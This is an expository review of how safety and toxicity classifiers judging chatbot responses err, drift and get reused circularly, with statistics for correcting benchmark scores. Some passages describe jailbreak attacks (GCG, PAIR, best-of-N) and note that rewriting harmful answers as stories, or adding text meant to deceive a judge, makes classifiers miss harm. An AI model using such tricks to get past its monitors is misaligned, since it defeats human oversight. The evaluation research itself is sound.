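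A chatbot can give the same harmful help as a list of steps or as a scene in a story. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes affect a classifier's verdict. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses at random from the 300 in JailbreakBench and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as formal news or as stories. They then had people label the rewrites without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals for all the bullet points and stories and for 99% of the news versions, so the rewriting rarely changed whether a response was harmful.

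The classifiers made the most errors on stories. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful responses each classifier missed and how many of the 50 harmless ones it flagged.

| Classifier | Missed, original | Missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
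| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 0.12 on the original responses to 0.36 on the story versions. It flagged 55 of the originals but only 39 of the stories, although people judged 50 to be harmful in each set. A chatbot could therefore score as safer on a benchmark just because it answered with fiction. This is a realistic change, since jailbreaks often ask for fiction.

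Llama Guard 3 did better, with its accuracy dropping only from 92% to 90% on the stories. Its false positive rate rose from 0.12 to 0.18, but that is a difference of only three responses, which could easily be chance. Bullet points slightly improved every classifier's accuracy. The news style raised the HarmBench classifier's misses from 6 to 12 and had little effect on the other classifiers.

Eiras and colleagues also found that text added to a response specifically to deceive a judge could make some classifiers miss every harmful response.

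The original accuracies may be somewhat too high. JailbreakBench appeared before Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, and Eiras and colleagues warn that the classifiers' developers could have trained on its examples or very similar ones.

### Near-chance accuracy on jailbreak responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports much worse results. It claims that judges of jailbreak responses perform, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. The judges were Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard, the HarmBench classifier and JailJudge, another model built for judging jailbreaks.

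The team chose 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They used five kinds of attack:

- They sent the plain request, sampling several responses.
- They used GCG and PAIR, both of which JailbreakBench also includes.
- They used GCG-REINFORCE, a version of GCG that also uses a judge's verdicts to choose the characters it adds.
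- They used best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered versions of the request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

Members of the team labelled 2,370 of the responses, and hired annotators labelled another 4,272. They saw the original request and scored the response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. Like the annotators for SORRY-Bench, they judged whether the model complied, even if the instructions it gave would not work. The team reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of their verdicts on whether a response was harmful.

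The preprint of *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the total number of labels as both 6,442 and 6,642, but the two groups of labels add up to 6,642, and the conference abstract gives that number too. The preprint also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. It reports that responses became less common as the harm score rose, which confirms that the harmful ones were the minority.

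To compare the judges, the team selected 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and target model, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The preprint gives the four judges' average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for Gemma 3 27B. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* reports that the same classifier was about 90% accurate on HarmBench's own validation data.

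The differences between combinations are less certain than the low average. The 2,746 responses are spread over 20 combinations of attack and model, or about 137 each, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points for each combination. The 45% could therefore reflect guessing rather than worse-than-chance accuracy.

Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 (for GCG-REINFORCE) to 0.64 (for GCG), where 0.5 is chance. Neither the individual judges' scores nor the average of all four had a consistent relationship with the five-point human ratings.

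#### Agreement without accuracy

The team also tested whether agreement among the judges could identify reliable verdicts. They measured it with a Judge Concordance score. If p is the share of judges that call a response harmful, the score is

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

H is the binary entropy, a measure of how evenly the judges are split. It is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they divide equally. With four judges, the possible scores are:

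| Split among the four judges | Concordance score |
|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 |

The concordance score is the same whether the judges all call a response harmful or all call it safe, and whether they are right or wrong. The team averaged it over the responses to each of the 100 requests and compared the averages with the judges' accuracy. High concordance did not reliably go with high accuracy, and for several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

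A second test also found shared mistakes. When three of the four judges got a response wrong, the fourth usually did too. One judge, for example, was right on 54% of responses overall but on only 17% of those the other three got wrong. The JudgeStressTest dataset contains the 971 responses that no more than one judge got right, which make up 35% of the balanced set. If four judges were each right 55% of the time and made their mistakes independently, about 24% of responses would meet that criterion.

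#### Keeping only the easier requests

The team's proposed remedy is ReliableBench, which contains the 41 requests whose responses the judges classified most accurately. On those, average accuracy was 70%.

Some of that improvement is probably luck, because the team used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard, some would have higher measured accuracy by chance, and selecting the top 41 would raise the average. With about 27 responses per request, this would add roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. The reported gain was 13 or 17 points, so some requests do seem easier to judge, but a fresh set of labels would probably show a smaller improvement.

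ReliableBench keeps only the easiest requests, which also changes what the benchmark measures. Accuracy varied between harm categories, so this selection could favour harms that classifiers already recognise. The 70% accuracy is still low for a judge, even with 59 requests removed.

### Why one classifier can score 92% and near 50%

Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 92% of the responses in *Know Thy Judge*, but a group of judges that included it did barely better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The studies differed in their attacks and target models, and more importantly in how the researchers chose the responses.

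Most attempts to jailbreak a model fail, and best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. Labelling every response would have used up the budget on refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore ran the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge first and sent human annotators only the responses it scored above 0.5. This means that StrongREJECT had classified every response in the dataset as harmful, and it was right about only 22% of them.

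This selection pushes accuracy towards 50%. In the test by Eiras and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 48 of the 50 harmful responses and 6 of the 50 harmless ones, so 92 of its 100 verdicts were right. Suppose that another judge gives the same verdicts, and a researcher keeps only the responses that this judge flagged. That leaves 48 harmful responses and 6 harmless ones, so the researcher uses 6 of each to balance the set. Llama Guard 3 flags all 12, so its accuracy is now 50%, although none of its verdicts has changed.

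By the same reasoning, StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced set in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however accurate it was on all the responses, because it flagged every one of them. The more a judge's mistakes resemble StrongREJECT's, the closer its own accuracy will be to 50%. On a balanced set,

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

If Llama Guard 3 kept its recall of 96%, its accuracy would depend on how many of StrongREJECT's false alarms it also flagged:

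| Share of StrongREJECT's false alarms that Llama Guard 3 also flags | Accuracy on the balanced set |
|---|---|
| 12% (its usual false positive rate) | 92% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 86% | 55% |

Llama Guard 3 would therefore have an accuracy of about 55% only if it repeated most of StrongREJECT's false alarms, missed many more harmful responses than usual, or did some of both. The selection also affects the AUC and the unanimous errors. One judge had already misclassified every harmless response in the dataset, so the dataset contains an unusually large share of responses that other judges are likely to misclassify.

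The responses did not become more harmful as the attacks progressed. The team suggests this is because filtering with StrongREJECT had removed many of the refusals from the early stages. The filtering also means that the claim about a coin flip applies only to responses that StrongREJECT flags, not to all responses to jailbreak attempts.

Wan and colleagues' test gives a rough idea of how accurate Llama Guard 3 is without this filter. They also used GCG, and one of their targets was the closely related Llama 3 8B. With the error rates from that test, Llama Guard 3's accuracy on a balanced set would be 96%. The requests were different and few attacks succeeded, but unusual text from GCG clearly doesn't always lower Llama Guard 3's accuracy to chance.

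Mistakes in the human labels can't explain the low accuracy either. If annotators mislabelled 5% of the responses in each direction, about a fifth of those labelled harmful would be harmless, because harmless responses were much more common. A perfect judge would then score about 90% on the balanced set, far above 57%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is most relevant to researchers who use a second classifier to check responses flagged by a first. On this evidence, the second classifier would add very little. Attacks that sample many responses to each request can also produce many false alarms, which made up 78% of StrongREJECT's flags. Llama Guard 3's false positive rate in Wan and colleagues' test was 2%, but at that rate, 10,000 harmless responses would produce about 200 false alarms. A benchmark that sends each request once would produce far fewer, and the results from unfiltered responses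 are a better guide for that use.

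## Updates, shutdown and circular use of the same tool

When a company hosts a classifier on its own computers, it can replace the underlying model, so the verdict on a response can change even if the text and the threshold stay the same. After the switch, nobody outside the company can check an old score or score new text with the old model. Researchers who download a classifier avoid this problem because they can keep the version they used.

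Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not ask for an earlier version. It announced some updates in an online group but told users that it could not notify them of every one.

### Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of these updates. RealToxicityPrompts came with Perspective scores from before September 2020. In February 2023, the team sent the same texts to Perspective again and counted prompts scoring above 0.5 as toxic.

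| | Published scores | February 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average toxicity of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, although their counts give 46%. The other attributes they checked also shifted, and threat and severe toxicity shifted the most.

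Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The score for a prompt containing the word "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. These extreme cases don't prove that the newer version was more accurate overall. Even if it was, its scores were no longer comparable with the old ones.

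In *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) had the same problem when they tested ways to make language models less toxic. Updates often changed the scores of identical text, and they warn that their results reflect only the version they used.

An update can also change a model's result by regrouping the prompts. Researchers usually report RealToxicityPrompts results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, as classified by Perspective. Suppose three prompts are toxic, with continuations that score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and two are non-toxic, with continuations that score 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.53 and 0.15. If a new version reclassifies the third prompt as non-toxic, the averages rise to 0.65 and 0.20, even though no continuation has changed.

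Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring only the continuations made models look less toxic, but rescoring the prompts as well cancelled part of the improvement, especially on toxic prompts. Most studies rescored only the continuations and kept the published labels for the prompts, so they mixed two versions of Perspective in a single result.

### Models that changed places in HELM

Mixing classifier versions is a particular risk for a living benchmark, which adds models as they come out. HELM launched in November 2022 and had tested 37 models by the following April. In its toxicity test, each model generated five continuations for each of the same 1,000 prompts. Perspective scored the continuations at the time, and HELM kept those scores as Perspective changed.

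In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models. HELM's main measure is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective classifies as toxic. It changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. Four of the models that moved were (the least toxic model ranks first):

| Model | Published toxic fraction | Rescored | Published rank | New rank |
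|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI's text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| Anthropic's stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |

On the published scores, text-curie-001 looked more toxic than text-davinci-002, but it looked less toxic once the same version of Perspective had scored both. The toxic fraction of text-davinci-002 didn't change, but the model fell three places in the ranking because other models' scores improved.

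The ranking was fragile in any case. After rescoring, a difference of only 0.011 separated 23rd place from 34th, so a small change could move a model a long way. The least toxic models hardly moved, and a reader who wanted one of those would have made much the same choice from either list. (Many of them came from Cohere, the company where Pozzobon and colleagues worked.)

Research on detoxification had a similar problem. The paper introducing UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, compared it with older methods using scores copied from a 2021 paper. UDDIA's published expected maximum toxicity was 33.2%, but when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later, they got 23.6%. A change of that size could make a new method look almost 10 percentage points better than an equally good older one. When they rescored all the methods together, UDDIA compared less favourably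 with the others than in its own paper.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers date every score, publish the model's outputs along with the scores, and rescore old outputs instead of copying figures from earlier papers. For living benchmarks, they suggest a control set, a fixed collection of texts to rescore whenever a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the benchmark's maintainers should rescore every earlier model too. All of this rescoring requires the service to still be running.

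### Perspective's closure and the score archive

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw planned to stop handling requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026. It says it is closing Perspective because there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. As of December 2026, no later notice appears to have changed the closing date.

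After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or add a new model to a Perspective-based ranking. To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues submitted 6.16 million texts from 77 datasets to Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, PolygloToxicityPrompts and nearly 2 million comments from Civil Comments.

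Each record has an identifier, scores for six attributes and the time of the request, but not the text. To match scores to texts, a researcher has to get the original dataset, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Perspective doesn't return the model version that produced a score, so the time of the request is the best substitute. If Jigsaw updated the model during those three months, the archive could contain scores from two versions without showing where the change happened.

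Researchers can use the archive to measure how far the labels in an older dataset had drifted by 2026. They can also run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. But they can't use the archive to score a new chatbot's responses, because it contains only scores and not the model itself. A team could train a model to imitate Perspective using the archived scores, but that model would copy Perspective's mistakes and add some of its own, particularly on text unlike the archived datasets.

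Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights (a model's learned parameters). They also ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's own weights, which would let researchers score new text after the closure.

### Which tools can repeat a score

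OpenAI's endpoint is also a hosted service, and the name `omni-moderation-latest` points to the current model. OpenAI warns that policies based on the endpoint's scores may need recalibration as the model changes. For example, the 2024 upgrade recalibrated the scores, so a threshold of 0.5 meant something different afterwards.

OpenAI offers a dated version of the model as well as this alias, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the endpoint for offering only the alias. Using the dated version keeps the model's behaviour consistent, but researchers have to request it deliberately, because software built on the endpoint may use the alias by default. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, describes one tool that defaults to the alias but lets users choose the dated version.

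A dated version is available only as long as OpenAI keeps it running. OpenAI has already deprecated `text-moderation-007`, a fixed version of its earlier classifier. By OpenAI's definition, this means it has announced the model's retirement, and requests will stop working after the shutdown date. Readers of a paper that names the version will therefore know which model produced the scores, but may not be able to repeat the work five years later.

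Llama Guard avoids this problem because a team can keep a copy of the weights, but its verdicts still depend on the prompt. Chao and colleagues added a category to the standard policy, while Wan and colleagues left out the list of categories. Two teams could use identical weights and still apply different rules, so stating only "we used Llama Guard 3" isn't enough for others to repeat a result.

Hartmann and colleagues describe Detoxify as the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so its definition of toxicity is much the same as Perspective's. It covers seven languages, while Perspective covers 18. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

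| Tool | Can researchers fix the version? | How long can they use it? | What else should a paper record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | No | Until 31 December 2026 | Date, attribute and threshold |
| OpenAI's endpoint | Yes, by requesting a dated version | Until OpenAI retires that version | Date, input format, and categories or threshold used |
| Llama Guard | Yes | As long as they keep the weights | Full prompt, category list, input format and threshold |
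| Detoxify | Yes | As long as they keep the weights | Attribute and threshold |

A classifier's verdicts can be repeatable and still be wrong. A saved copy of the first Llama Guard will keep missing the same harmful responses, but other researchers can at least find and measure those errors.

### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern a replacement themselves, and they set out ten requirements. Five are technical:

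- Every result should name a fixed version of the tool.
- The documentation should state what the tool measures and where it stops being valid.
- The tool should accept context, such as who is speaking and to whom.
- Its scores should reflect how far people agree about a text.
- Its developers should report accuracy separately for each language.

The other five concern governance. The tool should be independent of the companies whose systems it tests, and its weights and training data should be open. The communities most affected by abuse should help define toxicity. Outside auditors should check the tool regularly, and several institutions should share the funding so that it can continue if any one of them drops out. Hartmann and colleagues cite Dynabench, a testing platform that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, as a precedent.

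Some of these goals conflict. Recording who is speaking, who is the target and who labelled the text means holding more personal data, often about people who are already vulnerable to abuse. Maintenance is also hard to fund because research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing it.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't built or tested a system that meets these requirements, or estimated what one would cost. The requirements mainly reflect researchers' priorities. Affected communities and people outside the English-speaking world may have others. They also caution that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the volume of criticism is not evidence that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors.

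### Grading a system with its own filter

A classifier is a poor judge of a system it was used to build, even if it always gives the same text the same score. The clearest case is when a developer uses a classifier to block a chatbot's harmful responses, and a benchmark then uses the same classifier to judge the chatbot.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 requests, and 200 of its responses are harmful. The classifier catches 80% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The developer replaces every flagged response with a standard refusal.

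| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Blocked and replaced | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Let through | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The benchmark now grades the 1,000 final responses with the same classifier, threshold and input format. The 800 responses that passed the filter scored below the threshold the first time, so they score below it again. If the classifier also scores the standard refusal as safe, the chatbot's measured rate of harmful responses is 0%. The true rate is 4%, because users still receive 40 harmful responses.

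The measured rate would be 0% however bad the classifier was. If it caught only 10% of harmful responses, 180 would get through uncounted, and if it never flagged anything, all of them would.

Circular grading also distorts comparisons between chatbots. Suppose a second chatbot gives the same responses but uses a different filter, which has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. This filter also lets through 40 harmful responses and 760 safe ones. The first classifier flags 32 of those harmful responses and 38 of the safe ones, so the second chatbot's measured rate is 7%. The first chatbot's is 0%, although the two are equally safe.

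Using different thresholds for filtering and judging solves only part of the problem. If the filter blocks responses that score above 0.8 and the benchmark counts those above 0.5, the judge will flag the responses in between. It will still miss any harmful response that scores below 0.5, such as one in a category the classifier lacks. Developers could easily end up using the same classifier for both jobs with OpenAI's endpoint, since they can get moderation scores with each generated response, block the flagged ones, and later test the finished product with the same endpoint.

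### Circularity in training

Circular use in training is less extreme, because a model can still produce text that the classifier flags. If developers use Perspective to remove toxic documents from the training data, the model may learn from the documents Perspective misses and produce similar text, which Perspective is likely to miss again. If Perspective also removes harmless writing by gay people or in African-American English, the model may become worse at understanding and producing such writing, and a toxicity score will not show this loss. Human ratings, such as those Welbl and colleagues collected, can expose these false alarms.

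Training labels can cause the same problem. Suppose Perspective labels 10% of a dataset wrongly, and researchers use its labels both to train a new classifier and to test it. A classifier that copied Perspective perfectly would score 100%, while one that agreed with people on every text would score only 90%, because the test counts Perspective's mistakes as correct.

Morabito and colleagues tested Self-Debiasing, a 2021 method that shows a language model six descriptions of bad text and makes it less likely to use words that fit them. Its developers wrote each description to match one of the attributes that Perspective measures. Morabito and colleagues used 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective had rated among the most toxic, then used Perspective again to grade the results.

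The method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 51.9% to 24.4%. But the share still fell to 31.7% when Morabito and colleagues replaced the descriptions with their opposites, such as "polite, respectful, or reasonable language", and to 37.9% when they used meaningless strings of characters. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on describing toxicity correctly. The continuations may have become less toxic, or they may have changed in some other way that lowered Perspective's scores. Finding out which happened would take a measure other than Perspective, such as human ratings.

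It is unknown how much circularity has distorted published results overall. Hartmann and colleagues separately counted papers that use Perspective to filter training data and papers that use it to evaluate language models, so their survey doesn't show how often both happened to the same model. They acknowledge that their argument about a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search.

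A different classifier can reveal some of the errors that circular grading hides, if it makes different errors. Detoxify, for example, would be a weak check on a model filtered with Perspective, because both were trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Having people label a sample of the responses that passed the filter is a more direct test, because those responses would include any harm the filter missed.

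## How classifier errors change a benchmark's result, and how to correct it

With enough human labels, researchers can estimate how much a classifier's mistakes changed a benchmark's score and correct the score. The simplest correction needs only the classifier's false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR).

### From the true rate to the reported rate

A classifier flags the harmful responses it catches plus the safe ones it mistakes for harmful. If p is the true share of harmful responses, the share it flags is

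q = (1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)

In the test by Eiras and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had a false negative rate of 0.04 and a false positive rate of 0.12. Suppose it has the same error rates on a benchmark where 10% of a chatbot's responses are harmful. It correctly flags 0.96 × 10% = 9.6% of all responses and wrongly flags 0.12 × 90% = 10.8%. The reported rate of harmful responses is therefore 20.4%, about twice the true rate.

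| True harmful rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 54.0% |
| 75% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 87.6% |

Eliminating the last 1% of harmful responses would improve the score only from 12.8% to 12.0%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is FPR/(FPR + FNR), which is 75% here. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below that threshold and too low when it is above. The threshold can be much lower for a classifier that misses many harmful outputs. With the first Llama Guard's error rates on JailbreakBench (FNR 0.609 and FPR 0.09), it is about 13%, so that classifier would make any model with a higher harmful rate look safer than it is.

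### Working backwards from the reported rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (q − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

In the example, this is (0.204 − 0.12)/0.84 = 0.10, the correct answer. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Several recent papers, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), apply it to language models that act as judges.

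The denominator is also known as Youden's J, and it equals recall minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and safe responses equally often. Because the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies any error in the other numbers. The earlier tests against human labels imply these values:

| Classifier and test | J | Effect of a 1-point error in the reported rate |
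|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Wan and colleagues | 0.92 | 1.1 points |
| Llama Guard 2, JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 1.3 points |
| Llama Guard, JailbreakBench | 0.30 | 3.3 points |
| OpenAI's endpoint, Wan and colleagues | 0.23 | 4.4 points |
| Perspective, SORRY-Bench | 0.008 | 125 points |

Perspective's flags on SORRY-Bench carry almost no information about compliance, so no formula can correct its result. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) advises treating every estimate with more caution when J is low, instead of just switching to another formula. Fiedler also cites a 2003 epidemiology analysis which found that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the uncorrected one.

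The formula can give impossible answers. If Llama Guard 3 flagged only 8% of responses, a researcher who assumed an FPR of 0.12 would calculate a harmful rate of −4.8%. In a large sample, a negative rate would mean the assumed FPR was too high for those responses.

### Multiplying by precision

Two 2026 papers, *A Coin Flip for Safety* and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, propose a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. In the first paper, best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack on one model before this correction and the lowest after it.

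In the Llama Guard 3 example, the classifier flags 20.4% of responses, and 47% of those flags are correct (a precision of 0.47). Multiplying the flagged rate by the precision removes the false alarms and gives 9.6%, but this figure still leaves out the harmful responses that the classifier missed. Dividing it by the recall of 0.96 gives the true rate of 10%.

The precision has to be measured on the benchmark's own responses. Eiras and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on equal numbers of harmful and safe responses, where its precision was 48/54, or 0.89. Multiplying the share of benchmark responses flagged by 0.89 gives 18.1%, which barely corrects the result. The classifier's error rates are the same on both sets, but safe responses are nine times as common as harmful ones on the benchmark, so false alarms make up a much larger share of the flags.

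Published results show the same effect. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, harmful responses were less common in the second dataset than in the first. The best judge, JADES, had a lower false positive rate on the second dataset (3.9% against 5.8%), yet its F1 fell from 92.5% to 89.3%. The JailbreakBench judge classified 85.5% of the second dataset correctly, but its precision was only 64.7%.

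A precision correction also fails when a judge misses a lot of harm. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, people labelled 45.3% of the responses harmful. The published precision and recall imply the following rates for the HarmBench classifier and three small general language models:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
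| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The attack success rate for the same responses ranges from 3% to 53% depending on the judge. Multiplying each judge's rate by its precision brings the HarmBench classifier's rate close to the true rate but moves the other three further from it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends that papers report the corrected rate, but acknowledges that the correction doesn't fix low recall.

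The HarmBench classifier is the best of these judges, but its precision of 0.835 depends on nearly half the responses being harmful. On a benchmark where only 5% of responses were harmful, the same error rates would give a reported harmful rate of 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower it only to 16.7%.

### Error rates from the wrong data

The Rogan–Gladen estimator doesn't have this weakness. It works even if harmful responses are much more common in the labelled data than in the benchmark, provided the classifier's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes it suitable for reusing labels, since researchers tend to collect them once and then test many models.

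But error rates can change with the style of the responses. When Eiras and colleagues rewrote the responses in their test as stories, Llama Guard 3's false negative rate went from 0.04 to 0.02 and its false positive rate from 0.12 to 0.18. If a chatbot answers in stories and 10% of its responses are harmful, the reported rate is 0.98 × 10% + 0.18 × 90% = 26%. A researcher who corrected this using the old error rates would get (0.26 − 0.12)/0.84 = 16.7%, which is closer to the true rate but still two-thirds too high.

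### Ranking two models in the wrong order

If a classifier has the same error rates on two models, its mistakes don't change their order. The difference between the reported rates is J times the true difference, so the gap merely shrinks, apart from sampling error. Unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose the classifier has a recall of 0.90 on both models but raises more false alarms on model A:

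| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 8% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Reported rate | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Corrected with the average FPR (0.035) for both | 9.6% | 8.4% |

Model A is safer than model B but scores worse. This could happen if A explains its refusals in detail and B declines in one line, because some classifiers flag refusals that mention a weapon. Correcting both models' scores with the same average error rates leaves them in the wrong order and slightly widens the gap, because the formula divides by J, which is less than 1.

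Fiedler found this failure in real data, though the judges were grading correctness, not harm. They graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to maths and biology questions. In biology, one judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate with the wrong sign, making the weaker model appear better. In maths, where J was higher and more similar across the two models, the corrections worked reasonably well.

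Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. If the confidence interval for the difference in J excludes zero, the models need separate corrections. Sharing may be unsafe even when the interval includes zero, because a real difference can easily go undetected with a small set of labels. Estimating J separately requires labels for each model, which removes much of the saving from reusing labels.

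### False alarms over many samples

Many jailbreak benchmarks send each request repeatedly and count the attack as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. If the responses are all safe and the judge makes its mistakes independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in k responses is

1 − (1 − FPR)^k

If a classifier has a false positive rate of 2% and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one harmless response is 18% for 10 responses and 87% for 100. A benchmark that samples 100 responses per request and counts any flagged response as a failure would therefore show a model that always refuses failing on 87% of requests. Keeping that figure below 5% would take a false positive rate of about 0.05%, far lower than any measured for a useful judge in the tests above.

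In practice, the mistakes are not independent. A model that refuses 100 times may use similar words each time, and a classifier that labels one refusal safe will probably label the others safe too. The 87% is therefore probably too high for a model that repeats itself, and more realistic for attacks that deliberately vary the responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. About 22% of the flagged responses in its dataset were harmful. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of them was harmful would be 22% with one flagged response, 71% with five, and 92% with ten. But some requests may produce only false alarms, however many responses are flagged. It is more reliable to have a person check the flagged responses and count a success only when that person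 finds harm.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged responses

Researchers can avoid borrowing error rates from other data by labelling some of the benchmark's own responses. In a stratified audit, they take one random sample of flagged responses and another of unflagged ones. If the classifier flags a share f of all responses, and people find that a share a of the flagged sample and a share b of the unflagged sample are harmful, the estimated true rate is

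p = f × a + (1 − f) × b

The first term is the precision correction. The second adds the missed harm, which an audit of flagged responses alone can't measure.

A benchmark from MLCommons shows how much the second term can matter. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a test of 13 language models on 43,090 prompts about hazards such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. The first Llama Guard judged the 560,170 responses. MLCommons also considered Perspective, but was concerned about its weakness on some kinds of content, its biases across social groups and its reliance on a single toxicity score. It chose Llama Guard because the weights were open, so researchers could examine its design and later fine-tune it.

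Llama Guard flagged 4.8% of the responses. Three annotators then labelled 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses, and the majority vote decided each label:

| | Labelled | Harmful according to people | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 660 | 358 (54.2%) | 4.8% |
| Not flagged | 660 | 88 (13.3%) | 95.2% |

Putting these figures into the formula gives 4.8% × 0.542 + 95.2% × 0.133 = 15.3%, so the true harmful rate may have been about three times the reported one. Correcting only for precision would have wrongly lowered the rate from 4.8% to 2.6%.

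The 15.3% is a rough estimate because the sample didn't match the mix of responses in the benchmark. About 63% of the prompts concerned hate, for example, while the audit's labels were spread more evenly across hazards. Even if none of the unflagged responses about hate were harmful, the same calculation would still give about 8%.

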